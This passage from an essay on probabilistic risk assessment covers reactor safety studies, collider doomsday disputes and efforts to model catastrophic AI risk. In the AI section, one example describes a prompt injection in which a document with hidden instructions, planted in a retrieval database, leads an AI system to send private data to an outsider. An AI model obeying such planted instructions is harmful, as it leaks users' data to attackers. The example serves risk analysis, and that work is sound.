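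British law requires employers and plant operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a coal-mining case in 1949, they have had to pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, adds rough limits. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in almost all circumstances, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator has to keep looking for reasonable improvements.

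Kaplan and Garrick object to calling any risk acceptable in isolation, because nobody would take one without getting something in return. A large risk may be worth taking for a large benefit, and a tiny one is unacceptable if someone could remove it cheaply. The British rule partly meets this objection because it takes costs into account. A fixed limit leaves costs out, but it is harder for an operator to argue its way around.

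Some limits also depend on the size of the disaster. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed a curve that permitted small releases of radioactivity more often than large ones. He thought the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the curve to make the limit on large accidents even stricter.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission had political reasons for wanting a PRA. In 1957 it had published an estimate that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people, and an unpublished update in 1965 raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000. Officials wanted to show that such accidents were extremely unlikely, but earlier attempts to calculate the probability had produced no useful figure. According to Wellock, one attempt showed only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation, while another put the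 odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. When Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, proposed using fault trees in 1972, a technical adviser at the commission asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

Rasmussen's team of about 60 people spent three years and $4 million on the study, and estimated that a core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years. Nuclear officials had long talked of one in a million, so the estimate was 50 times higher than they expected, although the team also thought that most meltdowns would harm few people. Small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more to the risk than a huge pipe break. The unexpected result counts in favour of the method, since the sponsors had hoped for a different answer.

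Critics attacked the study anyway, and the NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. They could not tell whether the meltdown figure was too high or too low. The study had handled failures with a shared cause poorly, which probably biased the figure low, but it had also ignored operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which biased it high. They were sure only that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities, which its summary had put at about a factor of five either way. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

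Frank von Hippel, a member of the panel, doubted that the method could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already established. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by Science Applications, Inc. for the electricity industry's research institute, took the opposite view. It concluded that the study's average results were most likely too high by a factor of 12, and its error bars too small by a factor of 13.

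The critics' deepest objection was that no list of scenarios is complete. Rasmussen's team admitted that they could not prove they had found every important accident, but thought they had probably not missed any that would change the result. Kaplan and Garrick suggested adding a category called "other" to the list and estimating its probability from the fact that no such accident had happened yet. They also pointed out that the alternatives to nuclear power have unforeseen dangers too.

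The "other" category is a sensible idea, but a short record provides little evidence of its size. If unforeseen causes melted a core once every 67 reactor-years on average, 300 times the study's estimate for all causes together, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of no meltdown in the 200 reactor-years before 1975. Anyone who thought unforeseen causes were much rarer than this had to rely on their understanding of reactors, not on the lack of accidents.

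### Three Mile Island and the later record

The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps that they needed. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as major dangers, and they had expected the plant's structures to contain most of the radioactivity, as happened here. They had not foreseen this particular sequence, and the pressurised-water reactor they had studied was a different design. The accident brought PRA back into favour and, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, another short history, saved the team's report.

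One accident that resembles a forecast does not show that the forecast frequency was right. The later record is a slightly better test. American commercial reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years, with one meltdown. If the true frequency was one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 18 per cent. If it was one-twelfth of that, as the industry's analysts thought most likely, the chance was under 2 per cent.

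The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at the estimated frequency of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect one. Five large reactors have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. If the meltdowns were independent, the chance of five or more would be only 0.4 per cent, but a single tsunami caused all three at Fukushima. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is about 8 per cent. If we also exclude Chernobyl, a Soviet design very different from American reactors, the total is two, and the chance of two or more is about 26 per cent. Including smaller melts at early plants would make the record look worse. The original estimate was therefore probably somewhat optimistic for the world as a whole, but not by a factor of 100, which is respectable for a forecast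 of something that had never happened to a plant of this kind.

Recent calculations often give lower figures. Japanese utilities now put the frequency of core damage at their operating reactors between one in a million and one in 100,000 per reactor-year. These figures may be right, since plants have improved, but we cannot soon confirm them from operating experience. To be 95 per cent confident of a frequency below one in 100,000, we would need about 300,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or nearly 700 years with the roughly 440 reactors now running.

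Such figures depend on their assumptions, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected to several of them. It said that plant studies assumed ageing did no damage, although worn-out materials had killed four workers. The studies also assumed that the steel vessels around reactor cores could not fail and that workers made far fewer mistakes than they did in practice.

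### Downer on extreme reliability

A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years. A manufacturer would need three billion hours of testing without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a part fails less than once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to complete that test.

Engineers get around this by using backups. About 90,000 hours of testing without a failure are enough to show that one unit fails less than once in 30,000 hours. Two such units would fail together in about one hour in a billion if their failures were independent, but the tests do not show that they are. If one failure in 1,000 has a cause that disables both units, they fail together about once in 30 million hours, more than 30 times the limit. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that this reliance on backups shapes how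 regulators judge complex technology in general.

The sociologist John Downer concludes in *Rational Accidents* that tests and models should not be able to establish extreme reliability. Tests never exactly reproduce the conditions of service, and models depend on theories that may be wrong, so even a careful assessment can miss an error. His paper *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) discusses an airliner that lost a large part of its roof over Hawaii in 1988. Its designers had expected the structure to stop a tear before it spread so far, but many small fatigue cracks had joined up. Engineers could follow every procedure correctly and still miss a danger of this kind.

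Jetliners nevertheless seem to be about as reliable as the rules require. Downer says this is because the industry has flown similar designs for an enormous number of hours, changed them slowly and learned from its crashes. Calculation alone would not have been enough, as the Boeing 737 MAX illustrates. Its designers added software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. Two aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019. Congress then told the FAA to make manufacturers document more clearly how systems fail and how fast pilots react.

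Engineers have far less experience with reactors than with jetliners, and learning from reactor accidents means accepting much more harm. Learning from human extinction is impossible. A defender of PRA can reply that Downer's argument is about proof, and that a rough estimate is still better than none. That reply is fair for a target of one in 10,000, where experience can reveal large errors fairly soon, but it is much less reassuring for a target of one in a billion.

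### Comparison with arguments about existential risk

| | PRA of a reactor | Arguments about existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A design that engineers can inspect | Future events, some involving technology that does not exist yet |
| Scenarios | Thousands, from a systematic search | Usually a few |
| Probabilities | Failure records, tests and judgement | Impact records for asteroids, mostly judgement for AI |
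| Result | A curve, with a range of uncertainty | Often one percentage or expected value |
| Largest loss | 3,300 early deaths in the 1975 study | Everyone now alive, and up to 10⁵² future people |
| Decision rule | A limit, often with a test of cost | Usually the highest expected value |
| Burden of proof | On the operator, before start-up | Disputed |
| Evidence from experience | Component failures, near misses and a few accidents | Smaller disasters, which may be a poor guide |

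Engineers' analyses of rare disasters and Carlsmith's analysis of AI risk both use subjective probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick argue that when data are scarce there is nothing else to use. Lewis and colleagues also accepted such probabilities, provided that the people supplying them had enough technical expertise. But engineers use judgement to fill gaps in their data, whereas all six of Carlsmith's probabilities are judgements. This difference doesn't settle whether anyone can break AI systems down into parts with measurable failure rates.

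PRA also keeps the probability of a loss separate from its size. Bostrom multiplies the two, and a reader who sees only the product cannot tell whether it is large because the loss is likely or because the loss is enormous. A risk curve would show both, making it clear that readers still have to decide how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

A fixed limit avoids some of that difficulty. Someone who won't allow a reactor to melt down more than once in 10,000 years can reject a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies without counting trillions of future people. Defenders who think the risk from AI is several per cent could make their whole case this way. The limit is much less helpful for remote risks. Suppose a regulator allows an accident that kills 1,000 people once in a million years, and reduces the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths. An accident that killed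 all eight billion people would then be allowed only once in eight trillion years, and Farmer's curve would be stricter still. No test could confirm such a low frequency, and the same problem arises when radiation policy is applied to particle colliders.

Engineers can also use PRA to rank the weaknesses of a plant and fix the worst first, even if the total probability it gives is wrong. Lewis and colleagues recommended it for this kind of work, but advised against using it to calculate absolute probabilities without adequate data. A researcher could similarly rank the ways in which an AI system might cause a disaster. Many donors can't rely on a ranking, however, because comparisons like Greaves and MacAskill's with bednets need absolute probabilities.

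## What a very small calculated probability shows: the particle collider dispute

In July 1999 *Scientific American* published a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) might create a black hole. The new collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, was about to smash gold nuclei together at record energies. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in the same issue that a black hole was not credible, but that the collisions might conceivably make "strangelets", lumps of a new kind of matter. He thought a strangelet disaster was implausible too. Reporters still took up the story, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law review article about the dispute. By the end of the month, the laboratory's director had asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on the danger.

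Like the reactor engineers of the 1970s, the physicists assessing collider safety had to estimate an upper limit on the chance of an accident that had never happened. But this accident would kill everyone, so even a very low limit might not be low enough.

### The feared mechanisms

The four physicists, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, examined three dangers:

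- A strangelet would contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. If it had a negative charge, it would attract a nucleus, absorb it and grow. It might go on growing until it had turned the Earth into a dense ball with a radius of about 100 metres.
- A violent enough collision might tip empty space into a more stable state. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Physicists call this vacuum decay.
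- A collision might squeeze matter into a black hole, which would then swallow the planet.

Jaffe and colleagues quickly dismissed black holes at RHIC, because gravity in its collisions would be about 10²² times too weak to form one. They examined strangelets in more detail. A disaster would require that strange matter is stable in bulk, that small pieces of it last long enough to do harm and have a negative charge, and that the collisions produce them. They thought each of these unlikely. Strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so making one this way would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. One of their models predicted a single negative strangelet in about 10⁴⁶ collisions, or a 2 × 10⁻³⁵ chance of producing one over RHIC's planned ten years. No experiment could check such a number, so physicists also looked for astronomical evidence.

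### The cosmic ray argument

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting one another, planets and stars for billions of years. If collisions like RHIC's could destroy a world, some of these natural collisions should already have done so. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energy have taken place near enough, and long enough ago, for vacuum decay from any of them to have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Its chance of causing vacuum decay should therefore be below about 2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷, or 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The limit for gold is higher, at 2 × 10⁻²⁶, because gold is rarer than iron in cosmic rays.

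For strangelets, the obvious evidence is the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it and is still there. But a cosmic ray strikes a stationary nucleus on the Moon, so any strangelet would fly off at great speed and might break up before it stopped. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest, and intact. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this difficulty by considering cosmic rays that meet head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars, and would later make the stars explode. Let *p* be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet. The calculation then runs as follows:

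- The gas that forms a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶*p* strangelets on average.
- A typical galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars and is about 10¹⁰ years old, so strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶*p* of its stars a year.
- Such a galaxy has at most about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets added half as many again. Strangelets therefore destroy fewer than 0.0025 stars a year, which means that *p* is below 10⁻¹⁹.
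- RHIC would produce 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the chance of disaster is below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years.

Dar and colleagues concluded that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. This does not follow. If the risk were 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the chance of destroying the Earth over that period would be about 63 per cent.

### Kent's objection

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) pointed out this mistake and raised a more basic objection. About six billion people were alive at the time, so a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing them all means 120 expected deaths. Kent thinks no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. For anyone averse to risk, a gamble with the same expected number of deaths is at least as bad. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the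 supernova calculation, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population.

Different papers give different limits, partly because Jaffe and colleagues revised their report. The table shows the limits for ten years of RHIC, using Kent's account of the first version. "Lower energy" refers to the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, which Jaffe and colleagues thought more likely to make strangelets.

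| Evidence | First version | Revised version | Expected deaths at the latest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron hitting iron at lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon, gold hitting iron at lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron hitting iron at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Supernovae, fast destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | – | 120 |
| Supernovae, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 12,000 |

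Collisions between gold and iron at RHIC's energy are so rare on the Moon that they give no limit. Kent's own figures have also varied. The published version of his paper mistakenly doubled the weakest limit to 2 × 10⁻⁵, and he corrected it to 10⁻⁵ in 2015. An essay he wrote a decade later again uses 2 × 10⁻⁵, with about 100,000 expected deaths. The corrected figures, 10⁻⁵ and 60,000 expected deaths, are the ones that agree with Jaffe and colleagues' revised report.

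These numbers are upper limits rather than estimates, and Kent stresses that the true risk may be zero. The figure of 120 deaths is the largest expected toll from RHIC that the supernova evidence leaves open when theory is set aside. Jaffe and colleagues always said that the theory was convincing by itself. Kent accepts that this may be defensible, but he complains that they and others first presented the observations as sufficient. The first version of their report described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. Kent understands that the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knows of no attempt to get approval again.

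Kent derived an acceptable level of risk from British policy on nuclear waste, which he summarises as forbidding a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger, so by that standard the risk of killing everyone should be at least a billion times smaller, or below 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If the loss includes 10¹⁷ future lives, the figure falls to 10⁻²² a year. The supernova limit is two million times too high even for the looser standard, but the limit for vacuum decay meets both.

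Kent had already looked for gaps in the observational evidence in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000). He notes that the Moon's survival is no evidence of safety if only gold colliding with gold makes strangelets, and that the supernova argument fails if strangelets survive for more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. A strangelet made in a laboratory could then start to consume the Earth, while one made in space would decay before it ended up in a star. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that contrived assumptions could defeat every limit based on observation, but replied that this does not make a disaster any more likely.

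### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this kind of doubt into a general formula. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Let *X* mean that the disaster happens and *A* that the argument is sound. The disaster must happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*)

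The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*)

where P(*X*|*A*) means the probability of *X* if *A* is true. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is unsound and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The total is

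(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million. The report's own figure contributes only a thousandth of this. If the reported risk had been 10 per cent, the same doubts would hardly have changed it.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues give an example of each. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left an important reaction out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because some of its software used imperial units and some metric.

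"Probing the Improbable" collects error rates from science and medicine. Journals retract about six medical papers in every 100,000, but one analysis estimated that they would retract between 100 and 1,000 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors. Dar and colleagues' argument takes around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere in the argument.

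This evidence is only a rough guide to physics papers, because most of it comes from medicine and many errors leave a paper's conclusion intact. Still, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 doesn't look too pessimistic for a dispute in which both sides have had to correct their numbers. Kent's 2015 correction contains a new error. He divides the limit of 10⁻⁵ by about 2.7 and gets 1 in 36,788, but the answer is about 1 in 272,000.

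### A flaw in the safety case

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a flaw in the reasoning from our survival in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, published five years after RHIC began running. Even if vacuum decay had destroyed most of the universe, everyone able to think about the question would be living in a region it had missed, so our existence is poor evidence that vacuum decay is rare. For the same reason, the absence of a disaster at RHIC and later colliders is weak evidence that they were safe.

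Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence without this bias. People could have lived to see strangelets or black holes consume other planets, but this has not happened. For vacuum decay, they used the age of the Earth. If decay were frequent, most civilisations would live on planets that formed early, before decay reached them, but the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such natural catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years. They assumed that natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to cause one, which put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year. This limit is deliberately cautious and covers all three dangers, but it is about 500 trillion times higher than the earlier limit for vacuum decay and, unlike that limit, does not meet Kent's standard.

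The correction may also be flawed. Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objected that if catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving for a given time is the same whenever it formed. The Earth's late formation would then not be evidence either way. This objection is good for asteroids and strangelets but weaker for vacuum decay, which would also ruin regions where planets had yet to form. Vacuum decay is the danger for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument. Kent also thought that, on cautious assumptions, the factor of 1,000 might be only ten, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

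### Several arguments instead of one

The next dispute concerned the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Some theories with extra dimensions make gravity much stronger at short distances, and on those theories the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered with a series of arguments, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed:

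- Quantum theory implies that such a black hole would decay almost instantly, in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.
- If black holes did not decay, most would start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged ones too, and the Earth or the Sun would have stopped and trapped them. Both have survived for billions of years.
- A black hole might somehow be stable and also lose its charge, although no known theory allows both. It could then pass straight through the Earth if a cosmic ray made it, whereas a slower one from the LHC might stay. But it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to grow dangerous, unless gravity stayed unusually strong out to distances of more than about 20 nanometres.
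- If gravity did stay strong that far out, black holes made by cosmic rays would have consumed white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop them. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. This evidence rules out the danger for any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, so it overlaps comfortably with the argument about slow growth.

Neutron stars provide a further check. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but did not give a probability.

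If three arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a billion. That figure would be too low if a single mistake could invalidate all three. If there were a 1 in 100,000 chance that some misunderstanding of gravity did so, their joint failure would be about 10,000 times as likely. Giddings and Mangano reduced this risk by basing their calculations of a black hole's growth on how matter behaves far from it, where the physics is well tested, so their case does not depend on knowing what happens inside.

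Ord and colleagues praised this approach but did not think it settled the matter. Suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster given an unsound argument must then be below 0.15 per cent for the risk to be acceptable. They thought it too bold to assume the chance was that low without further argument.

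### Testing the formula

The weak point is P(*X*|not *A*), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it. The table shows how much the overall risk of disaster depends on this value when a report puts the risk at one in a billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is unsound | Overall chance | Expected deaths among 6.5 billion people |
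|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 650,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million | 13 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 6.5 |

This probability should be close to what a person would assign without the report, adjusted for whatever the error reveals. A mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe doesn't mean that the bridge will fall. Jaffe and colleagues' reply to Kent applies here, since a strangelet disaster would still need four unlikely conditions even if the evidence from the Moon were worthless. When Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw, nobody concluded that the Earth was in danger. A physicist could therefore defend a value far below 1 in 1,000. But the defence would be another argument with its own chance of error, so it could not justify an extremely low value by itself.

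Some people worried that the formula might rule out even dropping a pencil, since nobody can show with certainty that this won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. That reply is reasonable for pencils, but the collider differs because physicists have described how it might cause a disaster, and nobody has described a comparable disaster from leaving it switched off. The difference is one of degree, though, because basic physics has some small chance, as Kent allows, of leading to a discovery that saves many lives, which would count in favour of running the collider.

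The formula moves every estimate towards what one would believe without the argument, so it does not in itself favour people who fear disaster. Suppose an argument gives a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, has an even chance of being unsound, and is a person's only reason for putting the risk above 0.1 per cent. The person should then put the risk at about 2.5 per cent. In practice, though, the effect is lopsided, because doubt about the argument halves the 5 per cent but multiplies the one in a billion by a thousand, which raises the expected loss in proportion. The formula therefore helps people who fear very unlikely disasters far more than it helps their critics. The same reasoning would even raise the chance that Pascal's mugger is telling the truth, since the victim's reasons for disbelief could also be mistaken.

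In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), Kent recalls that colleagues resisted even the elementary point that a risk depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability. He thinks that research centres devoted to existential risk have since changed attitudes, and that CERN's early arguments would meet stronger opposition today. Counting future people, he puts the expected loss at the weakest RHIC limit at very roughly 10¹³ lives. But he also warns of Pascal's mugging. Before acting on a remote possibility with enormous stakes, he wants a minimum for its probability, a maximum for its impact and a search for other possibilities that matter as much. He uses similar reasoning to support research on physics beyond quantum theory, which he gives a small chance of transforming computing and AI. He argues that the research would be worthwhile even if his probabilities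 were 1,000 times too high, unless the problem of Pascal's mugging greatly reduces how much the impact should count.

### How to settle such disputes

Further independent arguments would help most where the existing ones are weakest. Dar and colleagues noted that their margin of safety was about 50,000 times smaller for collisions of lead nuclei at the LHC than for RHIC, which implies an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the probability of catastrophe over ten years. They advised physicists to improve on this limit. Kent suggests that more theoretical work, and perhaps cautious preliminary experiments, could have lowered the limits for RHIC before it ran at full power.

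It also matters who looks for the errors. Brookhaven's director chose who wrote its report, and Dar and De Rújula worked at CERN, which was planning similar experiments. The physicist Francesco Calogero complained in 2000 that many colleagues cared more about public relations than about complete objectivity. Kent, and later Ord and colleagues, recommended having one team argue that an experiment is safe and another look for flaws in the argument. Kent also wants experts with no stake in the experiment to take part. Critics can be useful without being hostile. For example, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes in a draft.

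Kent also proposes agreeing on an acceptance criterion before anyone calculates the risk. Otherwise, people can choose the criterion that gives the verdict they want. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven suggested that a collider is safe enough if it is less likely to cause extinction than an asteroid is, a risk Kent puts at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year. The supernova limit for RHIC, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, passes this test at the upper end of that range and fails it at the lower end. It also fails Kent's radiation standard. The judge Richard Posner compared costs and benefits instead, and concluded that RHIC was probably not worth the risk.

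Setting a limit also requires a way to show that an experiment meets it. If a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, it can show that an experiment meets a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year only if the yearly risk would be below 10⁻¹² even if the argument were unsound. A regulator who adopted that limit would have to say what evidence could show the risk is that low, or admit that the limit amounts to a ban.

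## Whether engineering methods can measure catastrophic risk from AI

Regulators have begun to ask AI companies for the kind of analysis that reactor engineers do. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use "state of the art" methods to model the large-scale risks that their most advanced systems pose to society. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define the state of the art, and that experts do not agree on what it is. The paper grew out of a workshop with 22 specialists, and its authors include developers of all the methods described below. They want risk modelling to succeed, so their long list of its problems carries some weight.

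Most AI companies now test whether a system has a dangerous capability and add safeguards if it does. These tests do not measure how likely anyone is to use the capability, how much harm would follow, or how much a safeguard would help. Supporters of risk models argue for them partly because they are meant to estimate all three. They can also cite the Reactor Safety Study, which proved useful despite similar doubts when it began.

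### Adapting PRA to AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) set out a version of the reactor method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors follow these steps:

1. They decide how detailed the assessment will be, and describe the system, its safeguards and its intended uses.
2. They work through a catalogue of hazards under four headings: what the system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society or nature it could harm. For each entry, they ask what would become possible if that one feature reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same.
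3. They trace pathways forward from a feature of the system to a harm, as in an event tree, and backward from a harm to its causes, as in a fault tree.
4. They put the harm in one of six severity bands, from marginal to globally catastrophic.
5. They put its likelihood in a band of odds instead of giving an exact probability.
6. They record their evidence and assumptions, and compare reasons with colleagues whose estimates differ. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

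One example is an AI system that consults a database of documents. An attacker adds a document with hidden instructions, and the system reads it while answering a routine question and sends private data to an outsider. A company can test every step of this attack.

Assessors also have to consider that an AI system can do harm either by making a mistake or by being very good at something nobody wanted it to do. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the second kind of hazard to cause the larger harms, and ordinary performance tests are worse at finding it than at finding mistakes.

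The bands avoid false precision, but the uncertainty grows quickly as a pathway gets longer. If the probability of each of four steps lies within a tenfold band, the highest possible product is 10,000 times the lowest. Teams that disagree are told to keep the highest reasonable estimate to avoid understating a risk. That is sensible for finding weaknesses, but a report card full of such estimates will tend to overstate the risks the team has thought of, without correcting for those it has missed.

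### Single scenarios and networks of causes

Jackson and colleagues compare two other approaches. In the scenario-based approach, modellers choose a specific kind of attack, divide it into steps and estimate how much AI helps with each. The result is usually an expected loss per year.

The other approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each item has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Evidence about one item then changes the estimates for the others. Modellers can include defences as well as attacks. They use the network to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled threat has crossed a limit at which a company might have to pause or submit to an audit.

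A Bayesian network can represent shared causes, which a simple chain of multiplied probabilities leaves out, but it needs many more numbers. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they can't easily show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

The workshop's participants expected to need several models of each risk, much as weather forecasters combine different simulations. Two models might give different estimates of a loss, but if the same safeguard reduced the loss most in both, that would be enough to choose it. This result is less reassuring if all the models leave out the same danger.

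### From a ransomware gang to a number

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) took the scenario-based approach furthest in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyber attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In one, a gang of about ten people breaks into the network of a small or medium-sized firm, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom. They first estimated the yearly loss from such attacks without AI.

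| Factor | Best estimate | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs of this kind | 10 | 1 to 40 | Counts of known ransomware groups, narrowed by reported and assumed shares |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Working time and past cases |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Some steps as wide as 20–90% | Nine uncertain steps, each put at 50–90% |
| Loss per successful attack | $0.8 million | Recovery alone $0.3–1.5 million | Surveys of firms and records of ransoms |

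The product is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Even this estimate depends on judgement. Murray and colleagues had three figures for the number of attempts a gang makes each year: 150 from the hours a gang can work, 350 from past successes, and 400 from how often they thought a gang would need to succeed to stay motivated. They settled on 200. At a 6.4 per cent success rate, each gang would succeed about 13 times a year, whereas the past cases suggested 30 to 40. Using 35 successes would nearly triple the estimated loss.

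The modellers could at least compare their result with recorded ransom payments. In the model, the ten gangs collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaled up to all the gangs they thought were operating, that comes to roughly $600 million, and the recorded total for 2024 was $813 million. The comparison is rough and doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up most of the loss, but a model that was wrong by a factor of 100 would probably have failed it.

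Murray and colleagues then estimated how much AI adds, using two sets of hacking tasks to measure an AI system's ability. They asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each had to make about 50 estimates, with a lowest and highest plausible value for each. The group then discussed its disagreements in a session led by superforecasters, and everyone estimated again.

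Murray and colleagues did this for only the ransomware scenario because it took so long. For all nine scenarios, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary specialists. Its probabilities for the steps of the ransomware attack were close to those of the human experts, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts expected AI to increase the total loss by much more than the model did, in some comparisons by more than ten times as much.

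These are the yearly losses from the ransomware scenario according to the simulated experts.

| Attackers' AI | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves every task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

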